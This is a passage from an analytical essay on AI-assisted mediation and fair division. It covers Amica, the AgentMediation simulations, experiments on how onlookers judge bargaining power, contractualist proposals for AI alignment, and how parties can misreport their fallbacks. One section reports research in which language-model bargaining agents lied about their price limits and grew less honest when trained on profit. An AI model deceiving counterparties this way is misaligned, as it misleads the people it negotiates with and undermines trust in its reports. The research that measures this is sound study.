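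High scores on preferences don't guarantee a fair share of the property. A wife who put most of her points on an old boat could get the boat and score well while her husband got the house. A later program, AssetDivider, addressed this by taking a target percentage for each spouse as an input. It then used the spouses' preferences to help allocate the items.

Australia now has a public service of this type. National Legal Aid developed Amica, which launched in 2020 for couples who are separating on fairly good terms. In *Low-cost online tool 'amica' assists more than 17,000 couples in separation matters*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland reports that it has supported more than 17,000 separation matters. She says it draws on 1,300 scenarios informed by family court cases, and that a lawyer checks every property division it suggests. A couple can see a proposed split for free, and pay $297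 for a property agreement or $990 for draft orders that they can file with a court. The service isn't suitable for cases involving family violence.

The couple first has to agree on statements about what they own and owe, and on what each contributed. Amica also takes account of the length of the relationship, each person's earnings, age and health, the care of any children, and future needs. A sample screen in amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property* suggests 45%, or $450,000, for the user and 55% for a former partner, Sam. The screen describes this split as "based on how lawyers would handle a case like yours". The user can accept it and send it to Sam, or change it and explain why.

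Amica thus uses a legal standard to propose the division itself, not just a starting point. Suppose a trial would produce the same 45–55 split but cost the user $60,000 and Sam $20,000. An equal-gains split from the real fallbacks would give the user $430,000, because a trial would cost the user more, while the legal standard would still give the user $450,000.

However, how well amica keeps leverage out of its suggestions depends on its data. When amica launched, Legal Futures' *Australia uses AI to help separating couples split assets* reported that the system's suggestions took account of how courts generally handle such disputes and of the agreements that similar couples commonly reached. Those agreements may include many in which one side accepted less because a trial was too expensive or frightening. A system that learns from them could suggest that someone in the next couple also accept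 less, even if neither partner is worried about going to court.

Whether the result is legally binding also matters. The South Australian Law Handbook's *amica* says the service can prepare either a non-binding written agreement or an application asking a court to approve the terms as consent orders. A couple who choose the non-binding agreement may later disagree about whether it still applies.

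AgentMediation simulates dispute mediation, and its AI mediators must list the legal bases for each proposal. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, used it to run more than 14,000 mediations based on 330 real civil disputes from a database of the Supreme People's Court of China. Language models played both the parties and the mediator.

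The researchers counted a mediation as successful if every party accepted the final terms. They also measured three other results on a scale from 0 to 100: the parties' satisfaction, their consensus on the main issues, and the risk that the dispute would still end up in court. A language model scored consensus and litigation risk. In one experiment, the researchers told all the parties to behave in a particular way.

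| How the parties behaved | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instructions | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 | 19.0 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 | 16.8 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.7 | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 |

All four measures were worst when the parties competed, but the best approach differed from measure to measure. Parties who put the other side's interests first had the lowest litigation risk, but were less satisfied than parties who looked for terms that suited everyone. Parties who avoided conflict accepted a deal less than half as often as those without instructions, yet their litigation risk was almost the same, because people who give up on a claim don't sue over it.

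These comparisons varied the parties' behaviour, not the mediator's reference point, so they don't directly rank different deals for the same people. But they suggest that training a mediator to minimise litigation risk could lead it to favour the wrong party. If Ana can't afford to sue, a split of 30 and 70 carries little risk of a lawsuit. An offer of 55 and 45 might carry more if Ben has a lawyer on staff and likes to argue. Satisfaction is also hard to judge from outside. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with legal experts was 0.36 for satisfaction and 0.67 for litigation risk. The experts' agreement with each other about satisfaction was only 0.34.

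None of the four measures checks whether the parties got what they were entitled to. The researchers separately tested how many of the legal provisions listed by human experts the mediator cited. The best model, a version of DeepSeek from early 2025, cited 30% of them without search results and 36% with ten. Newer models may well do better, but a mediator that missed about two-thirds of the relevant provisions would be poor at judging what the parties were entitled to.

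### What a list of rights leaves open

Some rights remain unclear even after a perfect search. If the mediator thinks there is a 60% chance that the equipment belongs to Ana, it could start her at 15 and Ben at 25, which gives her 45 and him 55. This is a reasonable compromise when the evidence is balanced, but it rewards weak claims. With only a 10% chance of being right, Ana would still get 2.5 more than if she had never mentioned the equipment. The cost of going to court would discourage her from making such a weak claim, but the cost of a cheap online mediation might not.

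A right can also be clear and still unjust. Mnookin and Kornhauser describe how American courts had moved from a strong presumption that mothers should have custody to a standard that favoured neither sex. This gave fathers more bargaining power, and some may have used it to pay less support instead of seeing more of their children. A mediator that followed the law would have made different proposals before and after the change to families in the same situation. Some of those proposals would have been unfair, unless a division is fair simply because the law requires it.

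And rights alone don't entitle Ana to 55. Owning the equipment entitles her to the 25 she could earn with it, and even a split of 30 for her and 70 for Ben gives her more than that. Compared with what each would have earned if Ben had returned the equipment, Ana gains 5 from that split and Ben gains 55. If she objects to the difference, she is asking for an equal share of what they can earn only by working together, and owning the equipment doesn't give her a right to that.

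## What people judge fair when one side has more power

Philosophers disagree about whether Ben's better alternative should earn him a larger share. Psychologists have asked people with no stake in similar cases to judge them. These onlookers' judgments matter for AI mediators because developers often train language models on human ratings. Unlike an acceptance model, which predicts when the parties will say yes, a model trained on fairness ratings predicts what onlookers will approve of. If onlookers think the stronger party should get better terms, a model trained on their ratings could favour Ben even when he would have accepted less.

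### Asking and refusing

*Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* (Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2024) reports five experiments with 3,025 people in the United States, of whom 2,802 passed the attention checks. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get both back, one man has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has less bargaining power because he loses more if they do nothing.

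Participants rated how morally appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to go down, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate). They were randomly assigned to judge either Sam's request or Frank's. Sam's request scored 62 on average and Frank's 39, although both men were asking for the same thing.

Other experiments used a flat refusal that left the other man to do the job. The first seven stories mostly varied what each man stood to lose, while five later ones varied each man's alternatives. In one of the later stories, Brian or George must spend a day travelling to the other's office to complete a deal. Brian could make a similar deal with someone else, but George has no other partner and his company is at risk.

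| What people judged | Main source of power | Stronger party | Weaker party | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A request | Less to lose | 60.3 | 42.1 | 0.67 |
| A refusal | Less to lose | 53.2 | 32.2 | 0.81 |
| A refusal, on five measures | Less to lose | 46.4 | 31.4 | 0.73 |
| A request, on five measures | Better alternatives | 54.5 | 51.9 | 0.13 |
| A refusal, on five measures | Better alternatives | 40.9 | 31.9 | 0.44 |

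The five measures are how appropriate, good, right and praiseworthy the behaviour was, and how good a person the man seemed. The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.81 means that a random rating of the stronger man's refusal is higher than a random rating of the weaker man's about 72% of the time. At 0.13 the figure is 54%, where 50% would mean no difference.

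Le Pargneux and Cushman conclude that people give the stronger party more leeway and hold the weaker party to stricter standards. But when the stronger man's power came from better alternatives, people still disapproved of his refusal, though less than they disapproved of the weaker man's. They rated the stronger man's refusal 41 on average, on a scale where 50 meant neither appropriate nor inappropriate.

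Ben's power also comes from a better alternative, so the last two rows are the closest to his case. The smaller effects in those rows may be partly due to the particular stories used. One of the first seven stories, about sharing a cab, also varied the alternatives, and its effects were 0.59 for a request and 0.52 for a refusal.

The third experiment varied how much the weaker man had to lose. In one story, Matt would earn a bonus of $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000 if he or a colleague rushed to the airport for a client's signature. His refusal to go scored 25, 21 and 21, respectively. Across all seven stories, the averages were 32.8, 30.8 and 31.3. The amount the weaker man had to lose made almost no difference, although Le Pargneux and Cushman had expected people to judge him more harshly as it grew.

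This is compatible with bargaining theory. The theory predicts a more unequal split when the gap is bigger, but the men in these stories can't split the job. Suppose Frank values his ring at 500, Sam values his watch at 20, and going down the well is as bad as losing 10. If Frank goes, he gains 490 and Sam gains 20, so the product is 9,800. If Sam goes, Frank gains 500 and Sam gains 10, so the product is 5,000. If Frank had dropped something worth 100 instead, the products would be 1,800 and 1,000. Nash's solution is the option with the larger product, so Frank goes both times. When only one person can do the job, all that matters is who has more to lose, not how much more. The result therefore doesn't show that people would ignore the size of Ben's fallback when dividing money.

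Participants may not have been thinking about bargaining. Le Pargneux and Cushman find it plausible that many of them used a simpler rule, that whoever has more at stake should do the work. Under that rule, each person's benefit is still measured against what they would have without a deal, even though the rule sounds impartial. A mediator that learned it could decide that Ana should concede the most because she has nothing without a deal and so benefits most from working together.

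No one in the twelve stories gained power by wronging the other person. Sam, for example, didn't throw the ring down the well. The experiments are therefore relevant to the 15 that Ben can earn with his own tools, but not to the 25 he earns by keeping Ana's equipment. Le Pargneux and Cushman expect people to condemn using power to extort others, as a mafia boss does, but they didn't test this.

### Negotiations and donations

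Questions about dividing money are closer to a mediator's task. *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions* (Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2025) asked people for the morally best split of a fixed amount between two other people in unequal positions. In the first study the two were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, and in the second they could trade with a third party. In both studies the answers overwhelmingly favoured the person with the advantage, and classic bargaining models predicted them precisely.

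The answers reversed when the money was a donation that required no agreement, and people wanted to help the disadvantaged person or treat the two equally. According to *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, a preprint from the same project, 887 people took part and the donation closely matched the negotiation in other respects. The reversal isn't just an American attitude to business, since *Hard bargains and even splits* reports it among 6,304 people in nine countries.

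The example of Ana and Ben shows how large such a reversal could be. In a negotiation, Ben gives up his 40 to take the deal, so an equal-gains split gives Ana 30 and Ben 70. If a charity instead gave them 100 and Ben kept his 40, someone who wanted them to end up with the same amount would give Ana 70 and Ben 30. Because of Ben's 40, Ana gets 20 less than an even split under equal gains and 20 more under equal final amounts.

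Neither rule alone explains both results. Someone who always wanted equal gains would split the donation evenly, since Ben keeps his 40 however it is split. Someone who always wanted equal final amounts would split the negotiated 100 evenly, since Ben gives up his 40 by taking the deal. A person who favours Ben in the negotiation and Ana in the donation must think that the need for an agreement changes what is fair.

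Malter and Metcalfe (2026), in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, found much less sympathy for the results of rational bargaining. They described two such results and asked people directly whether each was moral. Over 80% called one immoral, and "immoral" was also the most common answer about the other. The wording of the question may explain part of the conflict. A person can think 30 and 70 is the best split available to Ana and Ben and still think it immoral of Ben to insist on it. If so, a developer who asked raters to choose the fairer of two proposals could end up with a different mediator from one who asked whether each proposal was acceptable.

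### Past terms

People's judgments also depend on the terms the parties had before. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler described business decisions to residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone. In one case, a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15 raised the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% called this unfair. In another, a landlord learned that a tenant had taken a job near the house and was unlikely to move, so he raised the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned, and 91% called this unfair. The store and the landlord both had new leverage, but most respondents didn't think it justified charging more.

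A third case suggests why. A photocopying shop pays its employee $9 an hour. Unemployment rises in the area, and similar shops start hiring people for $7. Most respondents (83%) thought it unfair to cut the employee's pay to $7, but 73% found it acceptable to pay a replacement $7 if the employee left. The replacement has no better alternative than the first employee did, but has never had a deal at $9.

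Kahneman and colleagues call the earlier deal a *reference transaction*. In their account, a firm may raise prices to protect its usual profit when its costs rise, but may not raise them just because its customers have become more dependent on it. The strangers and colleagues in Le Pargneux and Cushman's stories mostly have no earlier deal, which may be one reason people let the stronger party use its advantage.

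A mediator could use past terms as its reference point. If Ana and Ben earned 80 last year and took 40 each, it would split this year's extra 20 equally, giving each 50. Ben's new alternative would matter only if it was worth more than 50. But if they had split the 80 into 20 for Ana and 60 for Ben, the same method would give Ana 30 and Ben 70. Kahneman and colleagues warn that an earlier transaction guides people's sense of fairness because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just.

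### What a model would learn from ratings

When developers collect fairness ratings, how they describe each case to the raters can determine the reference point. The table applies a rule suggested by the research to three descriptions, though real raters would be less exact.

| What the raters read | Rule they might use | Ana gets | Ben gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana and Ben are negotiating, and Ben could earn 40 without a deal | Equal gains over the real fallbacks | 30 | 70 |
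| Ana and Ben are receiving a gift of 100, and Ben already has 40 | Equal final amounts | 70 | 30 |
| Ana and Ben have always shared equally, and Ben now has an offer of 40 elsewhere | Past terms | 50 | 50 |

One risk is that a developer collects fairness ratings in one setting and uses the resulting model in another. Ratings of how to share a grant between a rich town and a poor one could teach a model to favour the weaker side. The developer might then use it for business disputes, even though the same raters might have favoured the stronger side if they had read about a negotiation. A model trained on ratings of commercial haggling could wrongly favour the stronger side when brothers and sisters divide their mother's furniture.

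Ratings depend just as much on what the description leaves out. Raters who know about Ben's 40 but not about Ana's equipment have no reason to discount any of it. A developer could test this by telling one group that Ben owns everything he uses and another that he is keeping Ana's equipment. If the second group rated a 30–70 split much lower, a model trained on detailed cases might learn to adjust fallbacks to reflect each side's rights. If the two groups gave the same ratings, training on more such cases wouldn't help.

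Combining the ratings into one answer can also hide disagreement among raters. Suppose 60% of raters think Ana should get 30 and 40% think she should get 50. A model trained to pick the most popular split would propose 30, and the minority's ratings would have no effect. A model trained to predict the average answer would propose 38, which none of the raters chose. Le Pargneux and Cushman say that some of their participants may have held egalitarian views. A model that learned only the overall pattern would miss those views.

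### Contractualism as a design for AI

These experiments grew out of a wider theory of moral psychology. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, argues that moral judgment aims at the agreements rational bargainers would reach. People can't negotiate everything, so they use shortcuts, such as following a rule, weighing everyone's welfare, or imagining how a negotiation would go. The paper accepts that someone who would suffer more from a deadlock gets less, and cites experiments in which people considered such divisions fair. However, it acknowledges in a footnote that some people have little or no bargaining power, and that many of us think these people still have basic rights. Bargaining alone doesn't explain where those rights come from.

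In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems on the same idea. In ordinary cases, a system would use a shortcut that takes little computation. It would simulate a full negotiation when a case is unusual and the stakes are high. They define a contract as an agreement that leaves everyone better off than their best outside option, without deception, manipulation or coercion. They hope this will prevent domination, in which one party imposes its view on the others.

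Levine, Franklin and colleagues don't discuss what a system should do when one party's outside option is much better than another's. All three proposals to Ana and Ben leave both of them better off than their fallbacks, so the definition rules out none of them unless keeping the equipment counts as coercion. The shortcuts favour different outcomes. A simulated negotiation that takes account of outside options could produce 30 and 70. A rule against keeping other people's property would favour Ana, and so would *universalization*, which asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. If everyone kept borrowed equipment to improve their bargaining position, people would stop lending it. Giving equal weight to everyone's welfare, which they suggest as a possible default, wouldn't decide between the three proposals, because each totals 100.

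Their experiment tested when a model should break a rule. They developed their prompts using stories in which a stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. In the hard cases, the reward is over $1 million and the damage is trivial, such as a few plastic forks stuck in the lawn. They then tested four models on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague nobody can reach. Models that simulated a negotiation gave nearly all the expected answers, while models that followed rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones.

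The expected answer was always the one that produced mutual benefit, so the experiment couldn't show whether mutual benefit is the right standard. It also required only a yes or no, so it didn't test how the gains should be divided. If Hank needs his neighbour's permission to earn $1 million, an equal-gains split gives the neighbour about half. But a yes is scored as correct whether it is based on the neighbour receiving $500,000 or $50.

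The prompt for simulating a negotiation included an instruction that models ignore "all prior assumptions about rights, virtue, and so on". This instruction makes sense in a test of whether the neighbour would waive a right in return for a benefit. In a mediation between Ana and Ben, it could remove the main reason not to credit Ben with Ana's equipment, and leave his 40 in place.

Gabriel and Franklin, who co-wrote that paper, have since recommended a modified version of the theory that centres on impartial deliberation (*Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, 2026). An impartial deliberator could still decide that Ben should get something for giving up his own business, but would need a better reason than his ability to hold out.

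### Should a mediator follow widely shared judgments?

A mediator needs a good reason to reject a judgment common to people in nine countries. Its designers can be wrong about fairness too, and thousands of outsiders are less likely to share the designers' blind spots. The parties may also find it easier to defend terms to their business partners, relatives or union members if most people consider those terms fair.

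The reversal in the donation studies strengthens this case, because it shows that people don't simply side with whoever is better off. They may have noticed a real difference between the two settings. Ben has to give up his own business to work with Ana, and it seems reasonable to compensate him for that, whereas he gives up nothing in a donation.

Le Pargneux and Cushman suggest that cultural evolution or personal experience may have shaped people's intuitions about fairness to match the usual results of bargaining. If so, people judge unequal terms fair partly because stronger parties usually get them. Their approval then isn't independent evidence that the terms are fair, even if people in many countries agree.

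Le Pargneux and Cushman warn that these intuitions may help inequality emerge and persist, and that reducing it may require going against some of our moral intuitions. For example, people think it is appropriate that Brian, who already has more business partners, gets the same benefit from his deal as George for less effort.

An AI mediator could strengthen this effect by applying the intuition repeatedly. Suppose Ana and Ben make a new deal every year, and each saves a tenth of their share to improve their fallback. Under equal-gains splits, Ana gets 30 in the first year. The fallbacks rise to 3 for her and 47 for Ben, so she gets 28 in the second year and 25.8 in the third. Under an even split, both fallbacks would rise by 5 a year, and the gap between them would stay at 40 for as long as Ben kept agreeing. If later raters saw the mediator's deals as normal, they might come to see them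 as fair too.

Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, argue that a full theory of moral judgment must cover both what people would agree to given their alternatives and whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just. Human raters could help a mediator with the second question, but a developer would have to ask them separately. For example, before showing raters any split, the developer could ask whether Ben should be able to count the money he makes with Ana's equipment.

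## How parties respond to each reference point

Whatever onlookers think of a proposal, it helps Ana only if Ben accepts it. Suppose his business improves and his fallback rises to 60, of which 25 still comes from Ana's equipment. The equal-gains split is 20 for Ana and 80 for Ben. The rights-corrected fallbacks are 25 for her and 35 for him, so the corrected proposal gives her 45 and him 55. Ben would refuse both that and an even split, because each gives him less than 60, and Ana would get 0.

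### When Ben refuses the fair deal

A mediator that thinks Ana's fair share is 50 or 45 could propose the nearest deal Ben will accept, 40 for her and 60 for him. This gives her twice as much as the equal-gains split. But Ben gains nothing from the deal, so he might as well refuse it, and the mediator may not know the smallest share he will accept. Suppose his chance of accepting follows a logistic curve with a midpoint of 60 and a scale of 10, and Ana accepts any offer.

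| Ana's share | Ben's share | Chance Ben accepts | What Ana gets on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 88% | 17.6 |
| 32 | 68 | 69% | 22.1 |
| 40 | 60 | 50% | 20.0 |
| 45 | 55 | 38% | 17.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 27% | 13.4 |

A mediator that could propose terms only once would ask for about 32, even if it served only Ana's interests. Asking for 50 would leave her worse off on average than the equal-gains split. With several chances, the mediator could start at 50 and work down, but Ben would soon learn to wait for a lower figure.

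The mediator could also propose the fair deal and accept the risk that Ben walks away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a strategic argument for this approach. If the law stops the only available rescuer from charging an exorbitant price, the rescuer may offer a reasonable one. The argument works when the stronger side still gains from the fair price. It would have worked on Ben when his fallback was 40, because an even split gave him 10 more than leaving. It fails when his fallback is 60, because he does better alone than under either fair proposal. Since a refusal would hurt Ana, the mediator should at least ask her before taking that risk.

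Another response is to improve Ana's position before anyone proposes terms. The philosopher Allen Wood distinguishes between interfering with exploitative deals and giving vulnerable people the resources to turn them down. Finding Ana other work worth 20 would move the equal-gains split from 20 and 80 to 30 and 70, but Ben would still refuse anything under 60. Helping her recover the equipment does more, because it raises her fallback to 25 and lowers his to 35. Ben would then gain from the even split as well as from the new equal-gains split of 45 and 55. However, this response delays the agreement, and the mediator is now working for one side.

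Finally, the mediator could decline to propose anything. Ana and Ben may still reach a deal by themselves, and the mediator avoids endorsing terms it considers unfair. But Ana might agree to 20, or to 10, without realising that Ben would settle for 60. The encyclopedia describes a similar problem for people who know enough to reject a deal that harms them but don't know that a better one is available. A mediator that has worked out Ben's limit could prevent this by proposing 40 for Ana and 60 for Ben.

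### Can a deal that helps both sides be worse than no deal?

An argument from the literature on exploitation suggests that there is nothing wrong with any of the deals Ben would accept, even 20 and 80:

1. Ben has a right not to work with Ana at all.
2. The deal makes both of them better off than no deal, both consent, and it harms nobody else.
3. So making the deal can't be morally worse than making no deal.

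The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called the conclusion the *non-worseness claim*, although he didn't accept it. Its appeal is clearest in cases of price gouging. People rarely blame someone who stays home after a hurricane, so it seems odd to blame someone who drives to the disaster area and sells generators at inflated prices, since the buyers are better off than if the seller had stayed home.

In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) tests the claim on an employer who offers a full-time job at a wage too low to cover food and shelter. The employer could pay more and still make a profit, but the worker has no better option and accepts. In Faraci's view, neither the worker's gain nor the worker's consent answers the complaint that the wage is unfair. If someone owes you $100 and offers $50, you may take it because you can't get the rest, but they still owe you $50.

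Defenders of the claim ask why helping someone a little should create a duty to help them more. Faraci agrees that this would be strange for charity. A rule that you must give away 10% of your income, but only if you give anything, would punish generosity. Employment differs because employer and worker create the profits together, and fairness can govern how they divide them even if neither had to take part. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) also argues that employers who are free not to hire anyone must still pay the people they do hire a non-exploitative wage, even if strangers would benefit more from the extra money.

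For Faraci, an employer can act wrongly by offering an unfair wage even when outsiders would be wrong to block the offer. This is because the employer could offer a fair wage, while outsiders may only be able to choose between an unfairly paid job and no job.

A mediator has more options than those outsiders, because it can choose among all the deals Ben would accept. One of the principles Faraci uses forbids dividing gains unfairly unless a fair division is impossible or otherwise impermissible. If that principle also applies to mediators, it supports proposing 40 and 60 when Ben won't take less, but not 20 and 80, because a fairer deal is available.

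The argument is even weaker because Ben has no right to keep Ana's equipment, though he has a right not to work with her. If he respected her rights and made no deal, she would have 25. The non-worseness claim therefore can't justify the equal-gains split, which gives her 20, though it can still support a deal that gives her 40.

Someone can also accept the claim without judging exploitation less harshly. The essay *Exploitation, Social Justice* suggests that neglect may instead be worse than we thought. On that view, Ben deserves at least as much criticism for walking away with 60 and leaving Ana with nothing as he would for insisting on a lopsided deal.

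All of this assumes that Ben's fallback really is 60. If the mediator will settle for whatever Ben accepts, Ben has a reason to say it is 60 when it is actually 40.

### False reports

Under an equal-gains split, that lie raises Ben's share from 70 to 80. Ana can exaggerate too, and each unit either of them adds to their claim raises their share by half a unit if the deal goes through. If she claims 50 and he claims 60, they appear to need 110 between them, so the mediator finds no deal even though the true surplus is 60.

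Starting from equality doesn't remove the temptation. Suppose Ben's true fallback is 40, and the mediator proposes the most equal split he says he will accept.

| Ben claims | Ben gets under equal gains | Ben gets under equal division with his claim as a limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |

He now gains nothing from a small lie, but claiming a fallback of 80 gets him 30 more than telling the truth, compared with 20 more under equal gains. A mediator that proposed 50 each whatever he said would give him no reason to lie, but it would lose the deal whenever his fallback really was above 50.

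The blog post *Lying in negotiations* argues that every bargaining solution based on the parties' utilities and disagreement point is "maximally vulnerable to lying". A party that knows the other side's preferences can misrepresent itself in whatever way makes the formula produce the outcome it likes best. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100, and Ben knows that Ana will accept anything above 0. He can claim that his alternative to agreement is worth 98, and a mediator that splits the gains equally will offer him 99.

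Ian Clarke, the founder of Mediator.ai, agreed on Hacker News that users could get better deals by overstating their BATNAs, but said they would risk losing a deal that honesty would have secured, so lying was not in their interests. He claimed that his system tended toward being *incentive-compatible*, meaning that honesty is each party's best strategy, but not that it formally met that standard.

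His argument holds only if Ben is unsure about Ana's fallback, since otherwise Ben could exaggerate his own without risk. Suppose Ben thinks Ana's fallback is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60. Ana reports hers truthfully, Ben's is 40, and the mediator splits the reported gains equally.

| Ben claims | Chance of a deal | Ben's average gain | Ana's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
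| 40 (the truth) | 100% | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 67% | 20 | 6.7 |
| 80 | 33% | 15 | 1.7 |
| 90 | 17% | 8.8 | 0.4 |

Ben does best by claiming 60, even though this loses a third of the deals. Ana bears most of the loss from his exaggeration. Clarke is right that lying can backfire, because Ben does worse by claiming more than 80 than by telling the truth. But that risk only limits how much he exaggerates. A slight exaggeration loses only the deals with almost no surplus to share and improves his terms in all the others.

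No formula can fully solve the problem. *Used Car Salesbots?* cites a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. When a buyer and seller each have a private limit and can refuse to trade, no procedure can in general secure every worthwhile trade and also make honesty the best strategy for both. Adding a mediator may not help either. *When is shuttle diplomacy worth the commute?* models mediators who gather information from the two sides. In that model, the incentive to lie to the mediator cancels any advantage, so the parties can reach every equilibrium outcome of mediation by talking directly.

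Language models that bargain for a user already misreport their limits. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, five models haggled over groceries. One seller whose true minimum was $1.29 claimed that $1.95 was a fair price with a markup of 1%. Another model scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete helpfulness), with 2 for withholding information without lying. Agents that knew both sides' limits, facing opponents that knew only their own, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3.

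The results support neither Clarke nor the case for lying. Agents made a deal at least 97.5% of the time, so their dishonesty rarely prevented one. However, every pair had room for a deal and up to six rounds to find it, so an agent could retreat from an exaggerated claim. The better-informed agents also got less than half the surplus, apparently because they gave way to the other side's ambitious opening offers. Training on profit then made the models better bargainers and less honest. If people send agents like these to talk to an AI mediator, its designers can't assume that lying will remain unprofitable.

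A mediator can ask for evidence, such as accounts or a written job offer. Suppose it sets a party's fallback to 0 if it catches them lying. Ben would then get 80 if he claimed 60 and was believed, 50 if he was caught, and 70 if he told the truth. He does better on average by telling the truth if the chance of catching him is more than one in three. Some fallbacks are hard to document, though, so a party without good records could be mistaken for a liar.

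A mediator that ignores what the parties say also loses information about what they value. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compared direct talks between two language-model agents with proposals from a mediator in 30 simulated markets. With complete information about what each side valued, the mediator came close to the largest possible total gain. With little or only rough information, direct talks produced a larger total gain because the agents could learn from each other's offers. The two set-ups also differed in their prompts and goals, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of information.

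Bargaining in two stages, as in the web-domain experiment, makes some lies pointless because the first deal records each side's fallback. Yang and Nyarko support this approach with an earlier procurement experiment. When the buyer's favourite location was also the cheapest for suppliers, 42% of bidders recommended it before the auction, when doing so could drive down the price, compared with 94% of winning suppliers after the auction. But parties can still exaggerate in the first stage, even if the mediator joins only in the second.

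### Investing in leverage

A party that can't get away with claiming a false alternative to agreement can pay for a real one. In *Game Over*, Eidenmüller (2024) expects AI to make it common for parties to agree quickly on the middle of a visible bargaining range. He expects sophisticated negotiators to respond by shifting the range, and thinks large businesses will do this best.

Under equal gains, Ben gets half a unit more from the deal for each unit he adds to his own fallback or removes from Ana's, for example by persuading another customer not to hire her. In the next example, the fallbacks start at the original 0 and 40, and Ana and Ben can each spend 6 before the mediation to raise their own by 20. The table gives their final payoffs after this cost.

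| Who invests | Ana ends with | Ben ends with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 30 | 70 |
| Only Ben | 20 | 74 |
| Only Ana | 34 | 60 |
| Both | 24 | 64 |

Each party does better by investing, whatever the other does. If both invest, the terms of the deal stay the same and each party has wasted 6.

If fallbacks serve only as limits on an equal division, Ana has no reason to invest in improving hers, because she gets the same share with a fallback of 20 as with 0. Ben gains nothing by raising his from 40 to 50, but each unit above 50 earns him a full unit. Spending 6 to reach 60 is still worthwhile for him, because he ends with 54 instead of 50, while Ana gets 40. The limit therefore discourages small investments and any investment by the weaker party, but encourages investment by a strong party who can get well past the halfway point.

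*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models this kind of contest. Two sides claim the same land. Each divides its labour between producing goods and making "guns", which can also stand for spending on lawyers. More guns give a side a better chance of winning a fight but leave less labour for production. The two sides then divide the land peacefully, using a rule they knew in advance.

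The equal-gains rule gives each side the same gain over what it could expect from fighting. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, each side gives up the same amount compared with the best deal it could get the other to accept. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lies between these two. If the two sides are identical, each gets half of the land under any of the rules, so the guns only reduce what they can produce. They make the most guns under equal gains and the fewest under equal sacrifice, so equal sacrifice leaves both sides best off.

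The reason is that the equal gains rule responds more strongly to threats than the equal sacrifice rule. Under equal gains, an extra gun improves one side's expected result from fighting and worsens the other's, and both changes directly affect the division. Under equal sacrifice, the gun affects the division only by changing the best deal each side could hope for. This effect is weaker because extra land is worth less to someone who already has a lot of it.

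Anbarci and colleagues found that there may be no rule that is best for both sides when the sides differ greatly or the disputed land matters little. But the differences had to be substantial, and in their simulations, equal gains was never the best rule for both.

Equal sacrifice would give Ana and Ben the same result as equal gains, because they are dividing money that each values at face value. With fallbacks of 0 and 40, Ana could get at most 60 and Ben at most 100, so a split of 30 and 70 leaves each 30 short. A mediator could instead weaken the effect of fallbacks directly, by giving the party with the better fallback an even split plus a quarter of the gap between the fallbacks, rather than half. Ana would then get 40 and Ben 60, and raising a fallback by 20 would earn only 5, less than the 6 it costs.

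Neither would then invest, and their combined payoff would be 100 instead of 88. Ana would have 16 more than after the contest, but Ben would have 4 less, so he would prefer the contest. If both had started with fallbacks of 20, each would end up with 50 under the weaker rule and 44 under equal gains, so both would prefer the weaker rule.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, extended the model to two countries that can trade after a peaceful division but not after a war, and added Nash's solution. The gains from trade depend on how easily one country's product can replace the other's, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The table applies their equations, with an elasticity of 3, to two countries that each start with 100 units of the resource.

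| How they settle the dispute | Each country spends on arms | Each country's final payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War | 50 | 50 |
| Equal gains | 41 | 83 |
| Nash's solution | 37 | 90 |
| Equal sacrifice | 31 | 97 |

When the products are harder to replace, with an elasticity of 2 or less, equal sacrifice leads to no arming. Each country's ideal division then leaves the other with enough of the resource to be a good trading partner, however weak it is militarily. Equal gains can also lead to no arming when the elasticity is between 1.5 and 2, but the countries may still end up in an arms race. Nash's solution always leads to some arming.

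Both models assume that the parties know the rule before they invest and can't make a binding promise not to arm. A company that publishes its mediator's formula makes the first assumption true for every future user. It could try to make such a promise possible by asking the parties to agree to a standstill as soon as they sign up, though they may have made much of their investment by then.

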